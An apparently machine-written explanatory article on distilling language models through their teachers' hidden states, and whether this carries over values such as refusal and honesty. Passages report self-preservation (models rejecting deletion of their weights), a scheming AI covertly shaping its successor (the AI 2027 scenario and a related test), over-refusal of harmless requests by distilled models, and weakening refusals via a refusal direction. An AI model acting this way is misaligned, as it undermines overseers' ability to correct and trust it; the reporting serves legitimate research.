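# Training a student model on its teacher's internal representations, and what this does for the transfer of values

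## What it means to supervise a model's internals as well as its outputs

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It was first used for compression. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and used it to replace ten speech-recognition networks with one, which kept more than 80% of the gain in frame accuracy that the ten had achieved together. In that form, the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Another form also penalises differences between the two networks' internal representations, as Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) did in *FitNets* with a hidden layer of an image classifier.

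Either form might pass on the teacher's dispositions as well as its skills. Developers care about some of these dispositions, such as a chatbot's tendency to decline to help with an attack or to tell a user an unwelcome truth. Supervising the internals could transfer them more faithfully, give the trainer more control over the transfer, or do neither. Most of the evidence comes from small models and from narrow behaviours that stand in for values.

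### Learning from the teacher's outputs

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. In an image classifier the answers are categories. In a language model they are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

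qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, or "softens" it.

Softening helps because much of what a teacher has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the gap reflects how much more a car resembles a truck than a vegetable. At temperature 1, both probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training.

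Suppose the teacher gives the photograph logits of 6 for car, 2 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot, and the student gives the same logits with the last two swapped.

| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

Training on the correct label alone cannot tell these networks apart, since both are equally sure of the car and both have a loss of −ln 0.982, or 0.018. The output distillation loss can. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write it as a weighted sum:

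L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_KD, where L_KD = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

The pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and α sets the weight of the correct label. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from softened targets, which shrink roughly as 1/T². At T = 4 the sum is 0.987 for this student, compared with 0.832 for one that matched the teacher exactly. The difference of 0.155, multiplied by 16, gives a penalty of 2.48. At T = 1 the penalty would be 0.07, so softening increases the penalty for confusing trucks with carrots about 35 times.

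For a language model, the same calculation runs at every token position, over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Another form of output distillation, which takes less compute, trains the student on text the teacher has written.

### What matching outputs leaves open

The loss compares teacher and student only on the inputs that the trainer supplies. Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, writes the objective as an average disagreement between the two, with each input weighted by how likely it is to appear in the training data. Two students can therefore reach the same loss and still respond differently to a request that was not in their training data.

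Papamakarios hopes only that a small student will agree with its teacher in the region of interest, not everywhere. That region is easy to define for a network that recognizes handwritten digits but much harder to define for values, because the cases that matter most, such as a new kind of jailbreak, are among those a developer is least likely to have thought of.

A teacher's outputs carry a surprising amount of information about things the student never sees. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used to train a student to classify digits. The student still classified 877 of 1,010 test 3s correctly, because it had learned something about their shape from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. Most of the remaining errors came from a bias that made the student answer "3" too rarely. When the experimenters raised that bias, the student got 996 right. But they used test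 performance to choose the size of the increase, and a developer can't do that for a situation nobody has anticipated.

Missing inputs only partly explain why a student fails to match its teacher. Stanton and colleagues distinguish a student's accuracy from its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs agree with the teacher's. They distilled image classifiers into students of identical design, which were therefore capable of matching their teachers. Agreement on test images still stayed below 80%, even after they enlarged the training set with synthetic images. Optimisation turned out to be a larger cause than the one they had suspected, which was that the data did not determine the right student (they call this an identifiability problem). In one experiment, after 5,000 passes through the data, a student agreed with its teacher's top answer on only 83.3% of the training images. Adding inputs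 reduced the identifiability problem but made optimisation harder.

### Why activations look like a remedy

Activations, or hidden states, are the vectors of numbers that a network computes at its inner layers for a given input. Current language models are mostly transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how information moves through one. Each token starts as a vector, and every layer reads from that vector and adds the result of its computation back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it can be hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and the model converts the stream into logits only at the end.

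A trainer with access to the residual stream can therefore compare far more than the final answer on each input, and can distinguish two students that reach the same answer by different routes. There is also some evidence that dispositions can be recognised inside a model. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on earlier work showing that refusal corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream, which an experimenter can use to weaken a model's refusals without retraining it. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, found that when ordinary output distillation eroded a student's refusals, the student's internal refusal direction had also moved, and its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts less well. If a disposition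 can be located in this way, a trainer might be able to copy or protect it directly, without finding examples that cover every case.

Supervising activations is a partial remedy at best. Like outputs, activations come from a finite set of inputs, so a student could match them all and still diverge from its teacher on other inputs. The individual numbers also have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Two models can therefore carry out the same computation with quite different activations.

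### Values, faithful transfer and controllable transfer

Values here are dispositions to prefer some outcomes or actions over others that hold across situations. This consistency separates a value from a habit or a recited rule. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, similarly puts less weight on ethical theorising than on the model knowing how to act well in a specific context.

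Transfer is faithful when the student acquires the teacher's dispositions, including on inputs unlike the training data. It is controllable when whoever runs the training can choose which dispositions the student acquires, and can later read or adjust them.

An experiment in *SafeSteer* (2026) shows how far apart these can be. Its teacher is a model that the researchers steered so hard towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. A perfect copy of that teacher would be a faithful one, and useless as an assistant. The student learned safety behaviour from the teacher without the habit of refusing harmless requests, which is what the researchers wanted. They had controlled the transfer, and the result was not a faithful copy. (They counted the student's refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that can miss an evasive answer.)

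A trainer can get some of this sort of control from outputs alone. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to repair a model whose safety training has been undone while keeping a skill it has gained. On harmful prompts, the student learns to match the output probabilities of the original, safe model. On task prompts, it learns to match those of the damaged model, which has the skill. The trainer chooses which teacher applies to which input. So to justify supervising internals, one has to show either that it makes this selection more precise or that it lets the trainer read and adjust the result afterwards.

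### Who would use such a channel

Developers typically use distillation to get a cheaper model from a large one. They have presumably tested the large model, so their main concern is that the student behaves the same way. Yet *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* says that evaluations of distilled models check whether the student kept the teacher's abilities on tasks, but not whether properties such as safety behaviour also transferred.

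A developer may also use an existing model to help train its successor, in which case the student may be larger than the teacher. Control then matters more, because a faithful copy would carry the old model's faults into a more capable system.

In the third case an AI system does part of the training work itself, which already happens to a degree. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 35% at launching them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports, from the company's account, that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over. It also reports that researchers who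 work on post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, credited people with every idea they named for the two latest models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), behaviours such as flattery mainly arise in post-training, so people still seem to be supplying the ideas in the part of the process that most directly affects values.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecasting scenario that its writers present as one of many possible futures, a misaligned system called Agent-4 outwardly complies with its developer while it prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. Researchers have since turned this idea into a test question. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model must choose whether to align its successor with its own values while making the successor appear to evaluators to follow the official specification.

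There is also experimental evidence, although it concerns training data and not activations. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to: the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes. The researchers then offered each model a say over the training data of a successor, in which six self-conceptions had equal shares. In 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the self-conception, the model raised the share of its own to half. A system that could set targets for its successor's activations would influence it more directly, and a human reviewer would probably find those targets harder to inspect than a file of dialogues.

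### The behaviours that stand in for values

No experiment can observe a disposition across all situations, so researchers pick a behaviour they can count. Good results on it can have several explanations. A footnote in *AI 2027* lists some of them for a model that appears to follow its specification: it may be following the specification temporarily as a means to another goal, it may be trying only to look compliant, or it may have learned the specification properly but only for familiar kinds of input.

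Refusal of harmful requests is the easiest behaviour to count, but the results depend heavily on the test. Budathoki and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one on harmless instructions. The attack success rate against the student rose from 12% to 40% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 3% to 5% on AdvBench, another such set. When the training text lacked the special markers of a chat conversation, the HarmBench figure was 30%. The student had learned to refuse before distillation began, so these numbers measure how much of its earlier training it lost and are weak evidence of what it took from the teacher.

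Counting refusals also hides the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless questions in a test of moral judgement, compared with 0.5% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. A score based only on harmful requests would miss this fault or even reward it. Anthropic treats both refusing a reasonable request and helping with a dangerous one as failures, and wants models to have the judgement to tell the two kinds of request apart.

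Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is closer to a value because it concerns honesty under social pressure. Experimenters usually test for it by checking whether a model gives up a correct answer or endorses a user's mistake. This works when the right answer is known, but it covers only a small part of honesty. Anthropic rules out even white lies, but it also wants Claude to be tactful, convey the right degree of confidence and volunteer useful information. A student that contradicted every user could do well on some sycophancy tests while meeting none of those other standards.

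Asking a model to choose between options, the stated-preference method, is the most direct way to measure its preferences but has the weakest link to its conduct. In Hao and Ho's experiments, every choice was hypothetical, among labelled options, and no model had tools or could act on its answer. The answers also depended on details of the question. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than untrained models did, which looks like a drive for self-preservation. But the same models approved 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the untrained ones, when the proposal was to shut the model down and give its work to an identical copy. A researcher who had asked only one of these questions would have described the disposition wrongly.

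## How hints, attention transfer and hidden-state alignment work

Training a student on its teacher's activations requires a way to compare the two networks. Outputs are easy to compare when two language models share a vocabulary, because both produce one score for each token in it. But the models usually differ in how many layers they have and in width, the length of each layer's vector. The trainer therefore has to decide which student layer to pair with which teacher layer, and how to compare vectors of different lengths.

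Researchers developed these methods mostly to make small models that stayed accurate, so none of the losses has a term for a disposition such as honesty. The losses can pass on a teacher's values only to the extent that those values affect the activations being compared.

### FitNets

Romero and colleagues wanted image classifiers that were deeper than their teacher but also thinner, to save computation. Such networks were hard to train at the time. With a budget of 30 million multiplications per image, ordinary training on labels failed for networks of more than five layers, and output distillation failed for more than seven. Hints let them train networks of 13 layers.

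A hint is the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers, the hint layer. The trainer also picks a hidden layer of the student, the guided layer, and trains it to predict the hint. Because the teacher's layer is usually wider, a small learned map called a regressor converts the guided layer's output into a vector of the right size. Other researchers often call this map a projector. The loss for an image x is half the squared distance between the two vectors:

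L_HT = ½ ‖u_h(x) − r(v_g(x))‖²

Here u_h(x) is the hint, v_g(x) is the output of the guided layer and r is the regressor. Training has two stages:

1. The student starts with random weights. The trainer freezes the teacher and minimises L_HT, updating only the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided one. This stage uses no labels.
2. The trainer drops the regressor and trains the whole student by output distillation, on the labels and the teacher's softened probabilities. Romero and colleagues at first gave the teacher's probabilities four times the weight of the labels, and reduced this to equal weight over 500 passes through the data.

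The second stage has no hint term, so the hints influence the finished student only through its starting weights. The guided layer can then drift away from the teacher's representation. This didn't matter to Romero and colleagues, who needed a good starting point for a network that was hard to train, but it would be a problem for someone who wanted the student's internals to keep resembling the teacher's.

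The regressor can easily become larger than the student. A layer in an image network outputs a grid of positions with several channels at each position, each detecting some feature. Suppose the hint is an 8 × 8 grid with 192 channels and the guided layer is a 10 × 10 grid with 64. A regressor that connected every number in the guided layer to every number in the hint would need about 79 million weights. Romero and colleagues instead used a convolutional regressor, which applies the same small set of weights at every position and would need about 111,000 in this example.

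"FitNets: Hints for Thin Deep Nets" tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The teacher had five layers and about 9 million parameters. The student had 19 layers and about 2.5 million parameters, and its 11th layer learned to predict the output of the teacher's 2nd layer. The student classified 91.61% of test images correctly, compared with 90.18% for the teacher. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the figures were 64.96% and 63.54%. These were strong results in 2014. The 1.43-point gap on CIFAR-10 means that the two networks disagreed on at least 143 of the 10,000 test images, so the student was not an exact copy of its teacher.

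A smaller experiment on handwritten digits separates the effect of the hints from that of the teacher's outputs. A student with 30,000 parameters had an error rate of 1.9% when it learned from labels alone, 0.65% with output distillation, and 0.51% with both output distillation and hints.

Romero and colleagues also tested whether the correct label could replace the teacher's hidden state as the target for the middle of the student. They tried four versions on CIFAR-10. In two, they first trained the lower half of the student to predict the label, then trained the whole network either on labels or by output distillation. In the other two, they trained both parts at once. All four students failed to learn. A network with label targets at every layer did learn, but reached only 88.2% accuracy. They argue that a label is too aggressive a target for an early layer, which may discard information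 that later layers need. The teacher's hidden state still contains that information.

Hints can also constrain a student too much. Romero and colleagues warn that the deeper the guided layer, the less flexibility the student has, because every layer below it must help reproduce the hint and only the layers above it are free of that constraint. They chose the middle layer of each network as a compromise. A developer who wants a faithful copy may accept some loss of flexibility or even aim for it. But a small student has limited capacity, and capacity used to reproduce the teacher's activations is unavailable for the task.

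### One training step by hand

Suppose that for the input x = 1 the teacher's hint is (2, 1). The student's guided layer has a single unit, which multiplies the input by a weight w = 1, so its state is s = 1. The projector multiplies s by two weights, a = 1 and b = 0, and outputs (1, 0). The loss is

L = ½ [(1 − 2)² + (0 − 1)²] = 1

The gradient shows how the loss changes as each weight rises:

- ∂L/∂a = (as − 2) · s = −1
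- ∂L/∂b = (bs − 1) · s = −1
- ∂L/∂w = [(as − 2) · a + (bs − 1) · b] · x = −1

All three gradients are negative, so raising any of the weights lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.1. The student's state is now 1.1, the projector's output is (1.21, 0.11), and the loss falls to 0.708.

The change to the projector alone would have lowered the loss to 0.81 even if the student had stayed frozen. A falling loss therefore does not prove that the student has changed much.

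A second input shows the limit of a narrow student. Suppose the teacher's state for it is (1, −2). Every output of this projector has the form (as, bs), so all its outputs lie on one line through the origin, and no such line passes through both (2, 1) and (1, −2). The lowest total loss any weights can reach on the two inputs is 2.5. A real student has hundreds or thousands of numbers in its state, but if it is narrower than its teacher, the same limit applies to a linear projector.

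### Attention transfer

A hint loss compares every number in a layer. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, proposed a looser target, which records only where in the image a layer is most active. At each position (i, j), they square the activation A_c of every channel c and add up the results:

Q(i, j) = Σ_c A_c(i, j)²

This gives a single grid, which they call an attention map. (It is a summary of activity, unlike the attention in a transformer, which is part of the computation.) They flatten each map into a vector, divide it by its length, and penalise the distance between student and teacher at each chosen pair of layers k:

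L = L_label + (β/2) Σ_k ‖ Q_S,k / ‖Q_S,k‖ − Q_T,k / ‖Q_T,k‖ ‖

Dividing by the length removes differences in scale, so a student whose activations are all half as large as the teacher's has the same normalised map. Because the map sums over channels, the two networks can have different numbers of channels without a projector.

The sum also discards which features produced the response at each position. For example, a layer might have one channel for fur and one for wheels. If the teacher's fur channel has the value 3 at some position and its wheel channel 0, they add 9 to the map. A student with 0 for fur and 3 for wheels also adds 9, so the loss doesn't penalize the difference, even though the teacher has detected fur and the student wheels. Similarly, a map over the words of a harmful request could show that a student responds to the same words as its teacher, but not whether it registers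 them as dangerous.

Even so, the coarser target worked better for accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained a student with 0.2 million parameters from a teacher with 0.7 million. Attention maps lowered the student's error from 8.77% to 7.93%, while matching full activations in the style of FitNets lowered it only to 8.51%. Output distillation lowered it further than either, to 7.41%. Attention maps may have worked better than full activations because a small student can reproduce a summary of its teacher's activity but not all the details. This result is encouraging for compression but less so for transferring values, which may depend on the details.

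They also tried matching gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each pixel changed. This compares what each network's answer depends on, not just where the network is active. In single runs with a different pair of networks, matching gradients reduced the error from 13.5% to 12.1%, while matching activation maps reduced it to 11.2%.

### Matching hidden states in transformers

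Researchers then adapted these ideas to BERT, a language model from Google that learns by filling in missing words. Its standard version has 12 layers, each of which produces a state of 768 numbers for each token.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Knowledge Distillation for BERT Model Compression*, match the state at only one position, a special marker at the start of the text whose final state BERT uses to classify the whole input. If ĥ is a state divided by its own length, their extra loss for one example is

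L_PT = Σ_j ‖ĥ_S,j − ĥ_T,g(j)‖²

where g(j) is the teacher layer that they pair with student layer j. They leave out the last layer, because the output loss already covers it.

DistilBERT, by Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, combines output distillation and BERT's usual word-filling loss with a term for the angle between the two states. Leaving out a constant, that term is

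L_cos = −cos(h_S, h_T)

Both formulas reward the student's hidden states for pointing in the same direction as the teacher's, since ‖ĥ_S − ĥ_T‖² = 2 − 2 cos(h_S, h_T). The methods differ in which layers and positions they compare. *LEAF* (2025), a later paper on distilling text-embedding models, notes that the DistilBERT paper doesn't specify the layers and that the DistilBERT code appears to use only the last one.

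Neither method has a projector, so the student must be as wide as the teacher. Both methods compare the states number by number. Both students begin with much the same coordinates as their teacher, because Sun and colleagues build theirs from the first layers of the pretrained BERT from which they also made the teacher, and Sanh and colleagues copy every second layer of the teacher itself. For two models trained separately, the comparison would be rather arbitrary, since the individual numbers in a residual stream have no fixed meaning, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out.

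A narrower student can't inherit the teacher's layers in this way. Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, start theirs from random weights and use a learned matrix W as a projector:

L_hidn = MSE(H_S W, H_T)

H_S and H_T hold the student's and teacher's states for all tokens in the text, and MSE is the mean squared error. In the smallest student model, W converts each token's state from 312 numbers to 768. A similar loss applies to the two models' initial vectors for each token.

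They also match attention. In a transformer, each attention head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of their length d, gives a score for that pair of tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head copies a weighted mix of the values. With the queries as rows of a matrix Q and the keys as rows of K, the scores are A = QKᵀ/√d, and the loss averages over the h heads:

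L_attn = (1/h) Σ_i MSE(A_S,i, A_T,i)

Jiao and colleagues compare the raw scores because this worked better and converged faster than comparing the weights after the softmax.

Attention scores have a gap like that of the image maps. They determine which tokens a head reads from but not what it copies from them. MiniLM, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLM*, partly fills this gap. It first matches the attention weights, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It then does the same for the relations between values:

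R = softmax(VVᵀ/√d), L = mean over heads and tokens of [KL(A_T ‖ A_S) + KL(R_T ‖ R_S)]

V holds one value vector per token, and A here stands for the attention weights after the softmax. For a text of n tokens, R is an n × n table however wide the model is, so a student of any width can match it without a projector. Rotating all the value vectors together doesn't change R, so the student can use its own coordinates. It only has to copy how similar the tokens' value vectors are to one another.

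MiniLM still needs the same number of heads in both models. *MiniLMv2* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2020) removes this restriction. It joins the vectors from all heads in each model, divides them again into an equal number of "relation heads" for teacher and student, and then matches query–query, key–key and value–value relations.

### Comparing models of unequal width

*Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching* (Dasgupta and Cohn, 2025) applies the relational idea to hidden states. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another.

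To compute it, one collects the teacher's and student's states for N tokens as the rows of two tables, H_T and H_S, and subtracts the mean from each column. The matrix Σ_TS = H_Tᵀ H_S / (N − 1) then holds the covariance between every number in the teacher's state and every number in the student's. Σ_TT and Σ_SS are the equivalents within each model. With ‖·‖ as the square root of the sum of squared entries,

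CKA = ‖Σ_TS‖² / (‖Σ_TT‖ · ‖Σ_SS‖), L_H = 1 − √CKA

CKA lies between 0 and 1, and rotating either model's states or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it. Estimates from few tokens are noisy, so Dasgupta and Cohn add up the covariances from several small batches before computing CKA. They developed their method for strongly compressed students. In their summarisation tests, a linear projector lowered such students' scores.

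CKA gives most weight to the directions in which states vary most. Suppose the teacher's states for four tokens are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A student whose state is a single number, with values 1, −1, 0 and 0 for these tokens, follows the teacher's first coordinate and ignores the second. Its CKA is 0.97 and its loss is 0.015. A student with the values 0, 0, 1 and −1 follows the second coordinate and has a CKA of 0.24 and a loss of 0.51. If a disposition appears in the teacher only as a small variation, a student could miss it and still score well.

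| Method | What it compares | Teacher layers | What must be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient KD (Sun and colleagues) | Direction of the state at one token | Every second layer, or the last few before the final one | Width |
| DistilBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | Direction of the state at each token | Apparently the last | Width |
| TinyBERT (Jiao and colleagues) | Projected states and attention scores | Every third, for a 4-layer student | Number of heads |
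| MiniLM (Wang and colleagues) | Attention weights and value relations | The last | Number of heads |
| MiniLMv2 (Wang and colleagues) | Query, key and value relations | The last, or one in the upper middle | Neither |
| CKA (Dasgupta and Cohn) | Arrangement of states across tokens | Evenly spaced | Neither |

### Matching how states change with depth

Some newer methods also supervise the path from one layer to the next. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logits*, treat the layers of a transformer as steps in time and call their method feature dynamics distillation. At selected layers, they apply each model's own output step to its hidden state, as if the model had to predict the next token there and then. This gives a vector y of log-probabilities over the vocabulary. One loss term is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's early predictions. The other compares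 how the predictions change from one layer to the next:

L_der = Σ_l [1 − cos(Δy_T,l, Δy_S,l)], where Δy_l = y_l − y_(l−1)

If the two models share a vocabulary, the vectors have the same length and the method needs no projector. But the method compares early predictions of the next token, so a feature that barely affects those predictions has little effect on the comparison, even if later layers rely on it.

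Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *MTA* (multi-granular trajectory alignment), vary the unit of comparison with depth. They start from evidence that lower layers mostly represent words and higher layers more abstract meanings. A grammar parser divides the text into words for the lower layers and into noun and verb phrases for the higher ones. For each unit i, they average the states of its tokens into a vector U_i, giving more weight to tokens that the teacher's states mark as important. The loss at one layer compares the distances between units:

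L_DSA = Σ_(i<j) w_ij [d(U_S,i, U_S,j) − d(U_T,i, U_T,j)]²

Here d is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and w_ij is larger for pairs of important units. If the teacher places "the old bank" close to "a river" in one sentence, the student should too. A second term matches individual tokens through a linear projector. Each training step took 1.85 times as long as in the method this one builds on, mainly because of the parsing, but the finished student runs just as fast.

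### The trainer's choices

In all these methods, the trainer chooses several settings that determine where and how closely the student has to resemble the teacher. No setting corresponds to a particular disposition, so a trainer can't use the settings to copy a teacher's honesty without its excessive caution, unless the two happen to appear at different layers or on different inputs.

The choice of layers determines which stage of the computation the student must reproduce. Jiao and colleagues paired a four-layer student with a 12-layer teacher in three ways. Evenly spaced teacher layers gave an average score of 75.6 on a set of language tests, compared with 71.3 for the bottom four layers and 70.9 for the top four. The difference was largest on a test of whether sentences are grammatical. But in MiniLM, Wang and colleagues got better results from matching only the last layer than from matching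 evenly spaced ones, by 0.6 points for a six-layer student and 1.1 for a three-layer one. In MiniLMv2, the last layer was best for 12-layer teachers, but the 21st layer was better for one type of 24-layer teacher and the 19th for another. Pham and colleagues got their best result with three matched layers and slightly worse results with four or five.

There seems to be no general rule for choosing a layer, and the best one probably depends on what the loss compares. All these researchers chose layers by task scores. Someone trying to transfer a disposition would presumably choose the layers where it is easiest to detect, which might be different.

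The choice of which tokens to match determines which parts of the text the student must process as the teacher does. Sun and colleagues matched a single marker token because matching every token takes more computation and might add noise. This suits a classifier, whose answer depends on that token. A chat model has no single token that summarizes the text, but a trainer could match, for instance, only the last token of each request, just before the reply begins. The student could then represent the rest of the conversation differently from the teacher.

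If hidden states are normalised before they are compared, two states that point in the same direction count as identical, even if one is much longer. This matters in current models because the size of the states can vary greatly with depth. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) reports that the residual stream in the Gemma 3 family can grow considerably from layer to layer. At the middle layer, the mean squared size of the activations was about 300,000 in the study's teacher but 100,000 in a smaller pretrained model of the same family. Without normalisation, a shallow student would receive a large penalty just for having fewer layers.

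The loss weight controls how much the student gives up on its other objectives to match the teacher's internal representations. Weights can't be compared between methods because the losses have different scales. Sun and colleagues tried weights from 10 to 1,000, whereas Zagoruyko and Komodakis typically used about 0.1. When they combined attention maps with output distillation, they lowered the weight during training so that the student could learn harder examples more easily.

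A more flexible projector can do more of the conversion itself, so the student's states don't have to resemble the teacher's as closely. According to Guigon and colleagues, most researchers now use a simple linear map instead of the more complex projector in FitNets. A trainer who keeps the projector after training can also use it to translate the student's states into the teacher's coordinates, which could help with reading or adjusting the student later.

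Finally, the trainer can match the internals first, as in FitNets, or together with the outputs. Guigon and colleagues note that researchers now often use a single stage with a combined loss:

L = β · L_label + α · L_output + γ · L_hidden

The student then has to keep resembling its teacher until training ends, and the trainer can raise or lower γ along the way. Jiao and colleagues used separate stages even for the final, task-specific part of training, usually making 20 passes through the data to match internal layers and then three to match outputs.

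The two schedules also require different amounts of computation. Guigon and colleagues calculated that for a student with 123 million parameters, a step of FitNets-style first-stage training takes about 44% of the computation of an ordinary training step, because it updates only the lower half of the network. A step of joint training takes about 3% more than an ordinary step. These figures exclude the teacher, whose outputs and activations they had computed and stored in advance. Storage was a tighter limit. For output distillation, they kept only the teacher's 128 highest logits at each token, but a hidden state has no obvious part to discard. Each layer's hidden state took 2,560 numbers per token, so they saved hidden states from only the middle layer of the teacher's 34.

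## What a low matching loss guarantees and what it leaves free

Suppose that a hint loss with a linear projector falls all the way to zero. For every training input, the projector P then converts the student's state exactly into the teacher's:

P h_S = h_T

Anyone who has P can compute the teacher's state from the student's. But P isn't part of the student. The student's answer depends on its own later layers, which don't appear in the equation.

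Suppose each model's later layers are a single matrix, V for the teacher and U for the student, so their outputs are V h_T and U h_S. If the hint loss is zero, then h_T = P h_S, and the teacher's output is V P h_S. The student therefore gives the teacher's answers if U = VP. But U doesn't appear in the hint loss, so minimising that loss doesn't bring U closer to VP. An output loss pushes U to act like VP, but only on the training inputs.

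Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that in networks with two linear layers, one hidden representation can support different functions, and one function can arise from many representations. They also used a construction that works in nonlinear networks, which adds hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights and so leaves the network's function unchanged. One could therefore give any student of this kind a perfect hint loss by copying in the teacher's hidden units next to the student's own and setting their outgoing weights to zero. The student would then contain the teacher's whole state and behave exactly as it did before.

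Braun and colleagues also measured how well linear regression predicts one network's hidden layer from another's, which is close to what a hint loss measures. Pairs of networks that computed the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs that computed different functions. Scores depended more on whether the predicting network also represented parts of the input that were irrelevant to its task, because such a network contains information that can be used to reconstruct many other networks' hidden layers.

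Training may remove some of this freedom. The same analysis shows that the task completely determines the geometry of the solutions least disturbed by small random changes to the weights, and methods that favour small weights may select for such solutions. Those methods would tend to remove a unit that has no effect on the output. A hint loss counteracts this for units copied from the teacher, because removing one would raise the loss.

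### A smaller student can drop the feature that matters

Suppose the teacher's state consists of two unrelated numbers. The topic feature t records what a request is about and has a variance of 100. The value feature v is 1 if the request is acceptable and −1 if it is harmful. The two kinds of request are equally common, so v has a variance of 1. The teacher uses only v to decide whether to answer.

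The student's state is a single number s, so it can fully represent either of these features but not both. The table compares the two choices, using the best linear projector for each and assuming the student makes the best decisions its state allows.

| Student's state | Squared error left | Variance matched | CKA | Decisions that agree with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = t | 1 | 99% | 0.99995 | 50% |
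| s = v | 100 | 1% | 0.01 | 100% |

Training on the hint loss alone would lead to s = t. That student reproduces 99% of the variance in its teacher's state, but its decisions about harmful requests are no better than chance. Adding an output loss would favour s = v, and the result would depend on the weights of the two losses.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) helps explain the high CKA score. It shows that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over randomly chosen readout targets, with a penalty on large readout weights. A feature with little variance needs large weights, so it contributes little to the average. The paper also defines a worst-case score, which is zero for this student because nothing in s helps to read out v. A trainer who already knows which feature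 matters could score agreement on that feature alone.

Features also account for very unequal shares of the variance in real networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two features of a 32-bit string: an easy one, the value of one bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The hard one was barely visible in a plot of the two directions with the most variance. Teaching the hard feature first reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

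Judging whether a request is acceptable is presumably harder than recognising its topic, and a model probably learns much of this judgement later, in post-training. Both the difficulty and the later learning would tend to give a value feature a small share of the variance. However, this extrapolates from simple features, and Lampinen and colleagues found that some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reversed the pattern.

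Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, show that a feature can be missing despite a high similarity score in real data too. They adjusted random numbers until these resembled recordings from monkeys' brains, according to one similarity score at a time. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was close to its maximum of 1, a decoder identified which of the two the animal was attending to less accurately from the artificial data than from the recordings.

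### A larger student has room for features the teacher lacks

A larger student can match the teacher exactly and still have space left over. Suppose its state has 5,120 numbers and the teacher's has 2,560. The projector P then maps 5,120 dimensions to 2,560, so there are at least 2,560 independent directions that it maps to zero. If n is any combination of those directions, then

P(h_S + n) = P h_S = h_T

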